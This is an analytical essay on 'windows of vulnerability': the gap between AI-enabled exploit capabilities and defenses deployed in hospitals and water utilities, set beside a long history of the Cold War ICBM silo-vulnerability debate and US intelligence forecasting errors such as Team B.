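# Windows of vulnerability between dangerous AI capabilities and adequate defenses

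## What is a window of vulnerability?

A window of vulnerability is the period when hostile actors can use an attack capability but adequate defenses are not yet in place. The idea applies to software, cryptography, biology and military forces, because defenses in each field take time to design, fund and install. It has drawn new attention now that artificial intelligence (AI) models can do part of an attacker's work.

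When a software maker learns of a security flaw, it publishes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. A hospital, like any other user, is protected only once it installs the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then build an attack on machines that still run the old one. This used to take scarce specialists a long time. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave recent patches for the Firefox browser and the Windows operating system to Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by their employer, Anthropic. For about four in ten of the flaws, the model wrote a working attack by itself, usually within hours. An intruder would still have to find a target, deliver the attack and avoid detection, but the step that most depended on rare expertise now took little human effort.

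Hospitals install patches slowly. According to *UPGRADE*, a program page from the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, makers of consumer products fix weaknesses in days or weeks, while health care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale". A hospital runs many connected devices, has few technical staff, and can rarely take equipment out of service for testing. Most hospitals also cannot rebuild the products they bought. The vendor has to do that and then test the result for safety, according to an article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event.

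A hospital with old software is in a window of vulnerability only once the people who would attack it can use a model capable of writing attacks. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to vetted organizations, so people who extort hospitals could not simply sign up for it. The window opens if they get a model of similar ability before hospitals have installed their patches.

The phrase "window of vulnerability" comes from Cold War debates about nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, some American strategists feared that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their underground silos. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) describes how this fear became a founding issue of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of nuclear hawks formed in 1976. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) recounts how prominent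 the idea was in American politics in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Soviet records later showed that the missiles had never become accurate enough.

### Three dates and a subtraction

To measure a window one needs three dates:

- the foresight date, when informed people can clearly foresee the capability;
- the hostile-use date, when hostile actors can use it;
- the defense date, when defenders have an adequate defense deployed.

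The time from the foresight date to the hostile-use date is the adaptation buffer, a term from the policy researcher Helen Toner. The time from the foresight date to the defense date is the defense lead time. The basic identity follows:

window of vulnerability = defense lead time − adaptation buffer, when the result is positive.

In an invented example, researchers see in January that AI models will soon be able to break into a common type of hospital scanner. Criminals have such a model by July, so the buffer is 6 months. The hospitals finish replacing the scanners' software in July of the following year, 18 months after the warning. The window is 18 − 6 = 12 months long. If the criminals had needed 24 months to get the model, the hospitals would have finished 6 months before them, and there would have been no window.

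The window is the time between the hostile-use date and the defense date, so the foresight date cancels out of the subtraction. Early warning therefore doesn't shorten the window by itself. Suppose the researchers in the example give their warning six months sooner. If the hospitals also start work six months sooner, the lead time stays at 18 months, the buffer grows to 12, and the window shrinks to 6. If the hospitals don't start sooner, the buffer and the lead time both grow by six months and the window stays the same. The subtraction works only if the buffer and the lead time are measured from the same day. Counting the buffer from the first forecast but the lead time from the day a budget was approved makes the window look shorter than it is.

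None of the dates is as precise as the arithmetic suggests. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner starts the buffer at a "clear forecast" of the capability. The episode description for *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, starts it when someone first demonstrates the capability, which may be much later. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and that it expected the trend to continue. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following April. The buffer for automated hacking is about four months longer if it starts with OpenAI's forecast than if it starts with Anthropic's announcement.

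Forecasts of this kind can be fairly good. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that researchers in early 2025 predicted the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% within a year. A year later, the leading models scored around 80% and Mythos scored 93%. But a coding score is only a proxy for the ability to attack real systems, and defenders must decide how much to spend based on that proxy.

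The defense date depends on what counts as adequate. A defense is adequate when it is deployed widely enough to keep expected harm below a stated level, so people who have different levels in mind will disagree about whether a window has closed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that a few weeks' lead time might have been enough for defenders against Mythos, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and other biological defenses take far longer. Their examples of defenders are the browser maker Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks, which control their own software. Such a company may be able to write its fixes in a few weeks, but publishing a patch is rarely enough. A hospital that waits a year to install it has a much later defense date.

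### Why the buffer runs out

Toner proposed the adaptation buffer in response to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by controlling chips, model files and the models' behavior. She accepts that the danger is real but objects to what such controls would have to target.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and the cost of training one has kept rising. A government that wants to monitor the frontier can therefore look for a small number of very expensive computing clusters. A fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, stays equally dangerous however many better models come after it. But it gets harder to monitor, because the cost of reaching it falls every year as chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi,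 Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. By the same logic, a rule against a fixed level of AI capability becomes more intrusive and less effective each year. Such a rule can only delay the hostile-use date, so Toner thinks governments should use the delay to prepare.

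One reply is that the frontier matters after all, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers who have an older one. Toner grants that this will work in some cases and counts it as one way to use the buffer. It works best for defenders who can act on what they find with the newest model. They may use it to find every flaw in an infusion pump, but the pump remains open to attack until its manufacturer ships a fix and the hospital installs it.

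Capabilities spread mainly through open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download, run and modify. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply remove the developer's safeguards from these models, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that nobody can take back a model once it is public. The open-weight lag is how many months earlier closed models reached the level of the best open-weight model. It is usually shorter than the buffer, because people may foresee a capability before any model has it. But the buffer can also be shorter than the lag, since thieves may steal a closed model or users may bypass its restrictions with prompts. Toner also raises the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case there would be almost no buffer.

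### The "defender's window"

In August 2026 a similar phrase came into use with nearly the opposite meaning. OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models with hacking abilities were "only a few months behind the frontier" and that organizations should use AI to repair their systems at once. Brockman concluded, "The defender's window is open now." OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that more than 100 companies joined, likewise refers to a "limited window" in which to strengthen defenses.

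Their window is an opportunity for defenders, who should want it to stay open as long as possible. It corresponds to what is left of the adaptation buffer. A window of vulnerability, by contrast, is a period of danger that defenders should want to close or prevent. For any one attacker and target, the defender's window ends on the hostile-use date, and if the defense isn't ready by then, the window of vulnerability begins that same day.

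### One capability, many windows

The hostile-use date, treated so far as a single day, varies by attacker because attackers differ in what they can already do and what they can obtain. These differences affect uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's success at a harmful task over the tools they already had. A state with its own hackers may gain little except speed, and may have been able to attack the same target for years. A novice can gain a great deal. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* reports researchers' finding that people with limited security training used Mythos to produce working attacks overnight. Criminal groups, which have skills and money, fall somewhere in between. Their hostile-use date may come once a mid-level model is good enough. An OpenAI official quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with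 AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* said that hostile groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm".

Defenders differ at least as much. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts nearly 49,500 community water systems in the United States, 81% of which serve 3,300 people or fewer. WaterISAC's *GAO Report* (2026), a summary of testimony by congressional auditors, lists aging infrastructure and workforce shortages among the sector's problems. Corman (2026), who runs a project on the resilience of water utilities, told Congress that Anthropic's early-access program for Mythos had included no vendors of industrial control systems, which run pumps and valves.

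The table shows how these differences affect the calculation. The figures are invented, and all count months from the same foresight date. The bank has a large security staff and finishes its defenses in month 4, while the small water utility waits for a vendor and finishes in month 18.

| Attacker | Can use the capability from | Window at the bank | Window at the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
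| State | month 2 | 2 months | 16 months |
| Criminal group | month 6 | none | 12 months |
| Lone novice | month 12 | none | 6 months |

A statement that "the window" for AI hacking is open, or has closed, is therefore incomplete unless it names an attacker and a defender. The number of open windows can also mislead. Most American water systems are small, and together the small systems serve only 7% of the people who get their water from community systems, so many open windows might expose relatively few people. But attackers also target smaller utilities. In July 2026 they struck more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and the places named so far have populations between about 1,700 and 80,000, according to Bluefield Research's *Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026).

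The length of a window is also separate from the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attack often has the advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system. Brockman expects AI to favor defenders in the end. Even if he is right, a cheap defense protects nobody until someone installs it, so a dangerous period can come first. If the balance favors attackers heavily enough, no affordable defense is ever adequate and the window never closes.

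### When a gap is dangerous

A late defense leads to harm only if five conditions hold at once: the capability works, a hostile actor has access to it, that actor has a motive, a target is exposed, and a successful attack would have serious consequences. These conditions roughly match the chain Bernardi and colleagues describe, which runs from an AI system's development, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact.

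For hospitals, the last three conditions are easy to establish. Attackers want ransom money, and hospitals have old software and patients who cannot wait. Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* cites FBI figures of 460 reported ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, against 355 on the next most attacked sector. During such attacks, ambulances may have to take stroke and trauma patients to hospitals farther away. Tests on particular pieces of software partly establish the capability. Access changed fastest in 2026. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), a bulletin from the health sector's security network, predicted in May that models able to find flaws without supervision would spread across the internet by the middle or end of the year. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took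 a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies to mean that the agencies no longer thought such abilities could be kept from malicious users.

The missile scare did not meet the first condition, because Soviet missiles were not accurate enough for the attack. Some American experts argued at the time that even accurate missiles would have been useless to Moscow, because a nuclear attack was too uncertain for anyone to rely on its success.

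Because all five conditions are necessary, defenders can work on whichever is easiest to change. A hospital that cannot patch a scanner may be able to disconnect it from the internet, which removes the exposure, or practice working on paper, which limits the consequences. Either measure may be possible months before the patch arrives. Either counts toward an adequate defense if it brings expected harm below the stated level.

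## Did the Cold War window of vulnerability exist?

The American missiles that seemed to be in danger were mostly Minutemen, about 1,000 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos on the Great Plains. ICBMs, bombers and missile submarines made up the American long-range nuclear force. By the late 1970s, many people in Washington assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* recounts that they expected the danger to begin in the early 1980s, once the Soviet Union had missiles that could hit silos, and to last until the mid-to-late 1980s, when the United States planned to field new missiles.

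Strategists call such an attack counterforce, the use of nuclear weapons to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons. It once made little sense against silos. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) explains that an attacker in the 1960s had to fire at least one missile at every silo and, because some would fail or miss, would use up more missiles than it destroyed. This changed when missiles began to carry multiple warheads. The largest new Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry up to ten warheads and send each to a different target. With ten warheads each, 210 SS-18s could deliver 2,100 warheads, or two for each of the roughly 1,050 American silos.

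The Soviet Union did build that many. By 1982 it had 226 improved SS-18s with ten warheads each, according to the Soviet records that Podvig published. The claim therefore depended on whether the warheads would land close enough to their targets.

### Nitze's argument

The best-known advocate of the claim was Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the sequence he feared. Soviet missiles destroy the American missile silos while limiting civilian deaths. The president still has submarines and bombers, but has lost the only missiles able to attack Soviet silos. The remaining weapons can destroy Soviet cities, whose people have by then left or taken shelter. If the president attacks those cities, the Soviet Union will destroy American cities with the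 missiles it held in reserve, so the president may surrender instead.

The chapter rates the chance of an actual surrender as extraordinarily slim. Nitze worried mainly about how Soviet leaders would behave if they thought a surrender was possible. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* (1974), he judged that the Soviet Union would not want a nuclear war even with overwhelming superiority. He expected it to use the advantage to make gains in local disputes, where an American president would be afraid to escalate. The Committee on the Present Danger, in which Nitze was active, warned in 1976 of "bitter choices between war and acquiescence under pressure" (quoted in the Journal of Civil Defense, 1978).

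Some of Nitze's colleagues objected at once. At a July 1976 meeting with Jimmy Carter, then running for president, Nitze cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, answered that this was a worst case. They thought it rested on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting.

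In his 1974 essay, Nitze also roughly estimated what an attack on the silos would take, measured in throw-weight, the load that a missile can carry over intercontinental distances. If 2,000 pounds gave a 95 percent chance of destroying one hardened target, then 1,200 targets would take 2.4 million pounds. He expected the Soviet force to exceed 10 million pounds, so most of it would remain in reserve. Nitze warned that the numbers were only illustrations. The 2,000-pound figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because the explosive power needed to destroy a silo depends on how far away the warhead lands, and doubling that distance requires about eight times the power.

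### From accuracy to silos destroyed

Estimates of how many silos an attack would destroy start with the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which an explosion still destroys a silo. This radius grows with the warhead's yield, or explosive power, and shrinks with the silo's hardness, which is the blast pressure it can survive in pounds per square inch (psi).

The second quantity is the missile's accuracy. Its usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. If misses scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

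kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance of destroying the target is one half, consistent with the definition of CEP. Because the ratio is squared, modest changes in accuracy can greatly change that chance.

With an illustrative lethal radius of 300 meters and a CEP of 250 meters, the ratio is 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo. If the attacker sends two, the chance that both fail is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14 percent, so the chance of destroying the silo rises to 86 percent. With a CEP of 400 meters, the chances are 32 percent for one warhead and 54 percent for two.

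Missiles also break down. The last two rows of the table assume that each warhead has an 85 percent chance of arriving and exploding.

| Lethal radius 300 m | CEP 250 m | CEP 400 m |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead destroys the silo | 63% | 32% |
| Two warheads | 86% | 54% |
| Two warheads, each 85% reliable | 79% | 47% |
| Silos left out of 1,000 | about 215 | about 525 |

An extra 150 meters of error more than doubles the number of surviving missiles.

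The formula agrees with figures from the time. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a one-megaton warhead aimed at a silo that could withstand 2,000 psi had a less than 50 percent chance of destroying it with a CEP of 1,200 feet, and an almost 90 percent chance with a CEP of 600 feet. Halving the CEP quadruples the exponent, so if the chance is 43 percent at 1,200 feet, the formula gives 89 percent at 600 feet. The lethal radius would then be about 330 meters, close to the 1,000 feet (305 meters) that von Hippel gives for a silo of that hardness. An example with a lethal radius of 300 meters is therefore realistic. It may overstate the attacker's chances, though, because the budget office treated one megaton as typical of Soviet weapons, while Soviet records list 0.4 or 0.5 megatons for most warheads on the improved missiles.

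The estimated chance of destroying a silo with two warheads is less certain than with one, because it assumes that the two misses are independent. If some unmeasured error, such as a local variation in gravity, pushes every warhead the same way, the second is likely to miss if the first does. The first explosion may also destroy the second warhead as it arrives, an effect called fratricide. Most analysts thought that an attacker could explode at most two warheads near each silo, and that even two would require split-second timing.

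The budget office calculated the results of an attack by SS-18s with a CEP of 1,200 feet. An attacker who used the second warhead only as insurance against failure of the first could expect to destroy 54 percent of the silos. Trying to explode both warheads at each silo would raise that to 62 percent if it worked but lower it to 44 percent if fratricide interfered, so a cautious planner would probably use the second warhead only as insurance.

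### What the Soviet records showed

In 1977 the Soviet Union began flight tests of improved versions of its three main multiple-warhead missiles. American intelligence estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 meters. The actual figures emerged much later, in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers give the improved missiles' CEP as roughly 350 to 430 meters. Podvig also found results there for one of the three missiles, which showed a CEP of about 400 meters, and the other two performed similarly.

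American intelligence estimated in 1981 that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos, and that the figure would reach about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. An earlier estimate had projected that by 1988 an attack would leave no more than about 17 of 1,000 silos. Podvig recalculated the damage using the Soviet figures for accuracy and yield and the actual number of missiles. He assumed that silos would fail at a blast pressure of 1,500 psi, that missiles were 85 percent reliable, and that no warhead's explosion would disable another warhead. He found that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had reported in 1981.

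Podvig's model matches the official projections when he enters the official figures for accuracy and yield, so the two results differ because of the missile data. He notes that such simple models tend, if anything, to underestimate an attacker, but the assumption of no fratricide tends to overestimate one.

The date of 1991 is consistent with Soviet deployments. The Soviet Union decided only in 1983 to develop the two missiles that achieved a CEP of 220 meters, and it began fielding them in silos in the late 1980s. By 1990 it had 114 in silos, each with ten warheads. These 1,140 accurate warheads were a little over half of what an attack with two warheads per targeted silo required.

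The Soviet test data also have limits. The missiles flew about 6,300 kilometers from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, but they would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers to reach American silos. Podvig could not correct for this because the necessary details are unavailable. Errors usually grow with distance, so a correction would probably make the missiles look even less accurate. He also had to convert the Soviet measure, a maximum error, into a CEP by dividing by 2.3. There is also evidence from outside the archive that the American figure was wrong. In 1985 the United States revised its estimate of the CEP of the SS-19, one of the improved missiles, from about 220 meters to about 390.

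Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force. That is a little too strong for 1991, when by his own calculation Soviet missiles could have destroyed close to three quarters of the force. The conclusion holds for the early 1980s, though not by an enormous margin. The example above suggests that missiles with a CEP of 400 meters could have destroyed nearly half the silos. Similarly, the budget office calculated in 1978 that a CEP of 1,200 to 1,500 feet (about 370 to 460 meters) would put 40 to 60 percent of American ICBMs at risk. Soviet planners had their own test results, so they had reason to expect hundreds of Minutemen to survive.

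American intelligence also overestimated the hardness of Soviet silos. Estimates ran from 5,000 to 25,000 psi, but the hardest Soviet silos could withstand only 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. This error affected the other half of Nitze's argument, which compared the missiles each side would have left after an exchange, but not the number of Minutemen a Soviet strike would destroy. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have been available after an American first strike in 1979, some 40 percent fewer than the American estimate, so the Soviet reserve that was supposed to frighten a president into surrender was less secure than it looked.

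### The submarines and bombers

Even with perfectly accurate missiles, the Soviet Union would still have faced most of the American arsenal. About half of American warheads were on submarines, and the submarines at sea were very hard to find. Bombers carried about half of the force's destructive power, measured by the area it could devastate. Submarines and bombers were the core of the American second-strike force, the weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. According to a 1980 American estimate, they could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value.

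An attack on both the bombers and the silos also had a timing problem, which the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), known as the Scowcroft Commission, described. Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases much sooner than ICBMs from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If the Soviets launched all the missiles together, nuclear weapons would explode on the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before any hit the silos, and the president could launch the Minutemen in the meantime. If the submarines fired later so that all the missiles landed together, the bomber crews would have warning of the ICBMs and most of the bombers on alert would escape.

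The Soviet Union could not have rehearsed such an attack. Because nuclear tests in the atmosphere were banned, nobody could test a real warhead against a silo or measure fratricide. The United States tested its missiles over the Pacific, and the budget office doubted that their accuracy there showed how they would perform over the Arctic. Soviet planners presumably had the same difficulty. The office calculated that an attack with a CEP of 600 feet would destroy about 900 American ICBMs on average, but with a 5 percent chance that about 250 would survive instead of 100.

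Nitze could accept much of this, because his scenario assumed that the submarines would survive. He thought a president would not dare to use them against Soviet cities while American cities were still standing. The budget office reported two objections. First, an attack limited to the silos would still kill millions of Americans, so Soviet leaders would have to expect retaliation. Second, the president could use the surviving weapons against conventional forces or isolated economic targets instead of destroying cities or giving in. Neither objection proves that a president would have retaliated, but a Soviet leader would have had to risk his country on the assumption that the president would not.

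The Scowcroft Commission made this wider view official. Its report repeated the mistaken estimate, judging that the Soviet Union "probably" already had the numbers, accuracy and yield to destroy almost all of the silos. But it argued that silo vulnerability, "viewed in isolation", was not a large enough part of the problem to justify emergency measures, because bombers and ICBMs protected each other and submarines backed up both. The commission recommended putting 100 of the new MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, although the MX was supposed to avoid the vulnerability of those silos. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, President Reagan endorsed the plan on April 19, 1983.

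The commission put the issue to rest, as Podvig writes, but only for the near term. It expected missile accuracy to keep improving and doubted that silos would remain reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century, so it also proposed a small, mobile, single-warhead missile. Its members hoped to provide the basis for a national consensus after years of argument over the MX, so their report is better evidence of what policymakers could agree to accept than of Soviet missile capabilities.

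### How the proponents could reply

Proponents of the window have a good argument from prudence. In 1979 nobody in Washington could read the Soviet test results, and new weapons took years to build. The MX, still in development in 1978, would not be available until the mid-1980s. A government that waited for proof that its silos were vulnerable might have stayed vulnerable for most of a decade. The fear was also technically plausible. Between 1978 and 1980 the Soviet Union tested a radar-guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, then shelved it. Podvig takes that decision as a sign that Moscow was not seeking a first strike. It also shows that the American estimate might have come true sooner if Moscow had gone ahead with the warhead.

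It is prudent to prepare for a threat that may not arrive, but that doesn't justify calling the threat certain or spending any amount to meet it. The budget office avoided exaggeration by tying its estimate of the risk to Soviet accuracy. About half the ICBMs were vulnerable if accuracy stayed near 1,200 to 1,500 feet, and over 90 percent if it improved to 600 feet. The office also estimated that buying the MX in a mobile form would add $25.2 billion, in 1978 dollars, to the $111.2 billion that the basic strategic force would cost through 2000. Congress could weigh that added cost against the risk without first deciding that the window was real.

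The argument about political coercion is harder to test. In an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Nitze agreed that superiority brings political advantages. The Scowcroft Commission worried that coercion could work if the public or its leaders simply believed that a Soviet attack could succeed. On this view, the window could do harm even if Soviet missiles were inaccurate, as long as enough people believed they were accurate. Nitze linked the Soviet nuclear buildup to interventions in Angola and Ethiopia, and he saw the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as confirmation of his warnings.

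All three came before the window was supposed to open. Nitze could answer that Soviet leaders were already growing bolder as the balance shifted. But he also told the interviewer that the relationship was not direct, since the weaker side knows it must show more courage. If superiority can make the weaker side either retreat or stand firm, almost any outcome fits the theory. Podvig thinks the supposed capability probably could not have produced real political gains, because the result of an attack was so uncertain and the American force so strong. If belief in that capability alone had given Moscow some leverage, Americans who announced that their missiles were defenseless would have added to it.

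Finally, Nitze was right that the threat was growing, since Soviet accuracy did improve. In the same interview, he conceded that the silos had not been especially vulnerable in the 1970s, but said that one could see the danger coming, "And it did happen." But a window of vulnerability is a claim about dates, and this one was supposed to open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles arrived. Proponents said the missing defense was a weapon that could survive a first strike and then destroy Soviet silos. The MX in a Minuteman silo did not meet that description, but the Trident II, an accurate submarine-launched missile, did. The United States began deploying it in 1990, before the Soviet force had reached even the level of threat that American intelligence had reported for 1981.

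## Why did intelligence agencies misjudge the gaps?

Besides misjudging missile accuracy, American intelligence made other large errors about Soviet forces, some of them underestimates. The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted and then negotiated with the State Department and the armed services. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares four decades of these forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union built. CIA analysts also reviewed their agency's record in April 1989. The table shows some of the largest errors.

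| Subject of the forecast | Date of forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 700–800 | at most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | December 1957 | up to 500 | 4 |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1970 | October 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1976 | October 1966 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |
| Share of long-range missiles and bombers replaced by 1985 | 1975 | over 90% | under 60% |

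American counts of existing Soviet weapons were generally accurate from the early 1960s, when satellites began to photograph Soviet bases. Later errors were mostly about weapons that the Soviet Union had not yet built.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

The "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s began with Air Force projections that the other agencies accepted. Analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they guessed at what Soviet planners would want and assumed they shared American priorities. Garthoff calls this habit mirror-imaging. Americans cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, so in 1954 analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to refuel bombers on the way to the United States. It acquired about 70. Soviet planners were more worried about the American bases and allies near their borders, and by 1960 they had more than twice the 700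 medium bombers analysts had forecast. American U-2 spy planes photographed the aircraft factories, and by 1958 the CIA had cut its estimate of the heavy bombers.

By then a "missile gap" had replaced the bomber gap. Until March 1957, analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast hundreds of missiles soon afterward. The CIA reviewers noted that analysts also took seriously Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his country would turn out ICBMs like sausages. When Soviet missile tests then stopped for a long period, Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. Satellite photographs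 in 1961 showed that Soviet leaders had fielded only a handful of their first ICBM model and were waiting for a better one.

After the better models arrived, the forecasts were too low for six years. Analysts reasoned that a few hundred protected missiles would deter an American attack, so the Soviet Union would have little reason to build more. The United States was a counterexample, since it also wanted deterrence but had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. A 1976 CIA review concluded that the analysts had overrated Soviet worries about provoking the United States and underrated the Soviet military's pressure to keep building.

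The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the low forecasts famous in a 1974 article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" An article in The New York Review of Books rejected his claim that American agencies consistently underestimated Soviet strength, arguing that the danger had rarely exceeded the government's own worst case. The Soviet ICBM force of 1970 was one exception. Even the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic agency, had forecast no more than 900 missiles for that year.

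In the 1970s the forecasts became too high again. The CIA reviewers looked at 17 weapon systems and found that analysts had expected ten too early, six at about the right time and one too late. A new heavy bomber that analysts expected in 1978 appeared in 1988. Every estimate published from 1974 through 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would replace its old weapons, even in scenarios that assumed low Soviet effort. The forecasts of total warheads looked better for a while, but only because analysts made two errors that canceled out. They expected new missiles too soon, and they underestimated by about half how many warheads submarine missiles would carry.

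### Team B

By the mid-1970s, the low forecasts of the previous decade had made the CIA easy to criticize. Several hard-line members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the CIA's analysts were still too complacent. They proposed giving the same secret data to outsiders who were more suspicious of Soviet aims, and having them criticize the official estimate and write a competing one. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

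The outside panel on Soviet objectives became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. Paul Nitze took part, as did Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms control official. Two smaller panels studied missile accuracy and air defenses.

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable". It warned that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly. Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B forecast 500 Backfire medium bombers by 1984, when the actual number was 235. It also denied that economic limits were restraining the Soviet buildup, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. American intelligence had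 found no sign of a Soviet device that could detect submarines by means other than sound, and Team B considered this ominous. By that reasoning, finding the device and failing to find it would both be signs of danger, so no evidence could correct it.

Accounts differ on how much Team B changed later estimates. Garthoff thinks Team B made the CIA's language about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged like-minded officers in the Air Force, but had little other direct effect. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* gives it more weight. After 1976, the official estimate of the CEP of the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles fell from 470 meters to about 400. Soviet records put the figure at 650 to 700 meters, so the change made the estimate less accurate. Both accounts can be right. The larger revision, which created the supposed window, followed Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978.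 But Team B's conclusions had quickly leaked to the press, so the public had already heard the alarming version.

The panel's defenders mostly praise its method. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's chapter, conceded that some of the panel's conclusions were wrong. But he argued that it made analysts consider that Soviet leaders might think differently from Americans and might believe nuclear superiority was worth a lot of money. Later interviews with Soviet officials partly support him. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report that the Soviet Union did want to have more ICBMs than the United States. But the interviews contradict Pipes's view that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. A 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study had found that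 the Soviet Union would lose even if it struck first.

Richard Betts regretted that the exercise ended without a full confrontation between the two teams. The exercise also had only one outside team on Soviet objectives, chosen for its suspicion of Moscow. Such a panel is good at finding where an estimate is too low, but nobody had the job of finding where it was too high.

### Where the errors came from

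Satellite images showed analysts what the Soviet Union had built but not why, and analysts often inferred its intentions from its capabilities. They saw it add thousands of warheads and concluded that it wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Former Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials gave another explanation when Hines (1995) interviewed them for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. They said that the defense industry largely decided what to build and delivered more weapons than the armed forces requested. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industry leaders objected that workers would lose their jobs. In 1976 Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent his career in the arms industry, became defense minister, and one general later said that the armed forces had been "taken over by the enemy". Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored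 the interviews, was not entirely persuaded that industrialists had so much power. But Podvig's archival research supports the interviewees' account. It indicates that Moscow approved three different multiple-warhead missiles largely to satisfy competing design bureaus.

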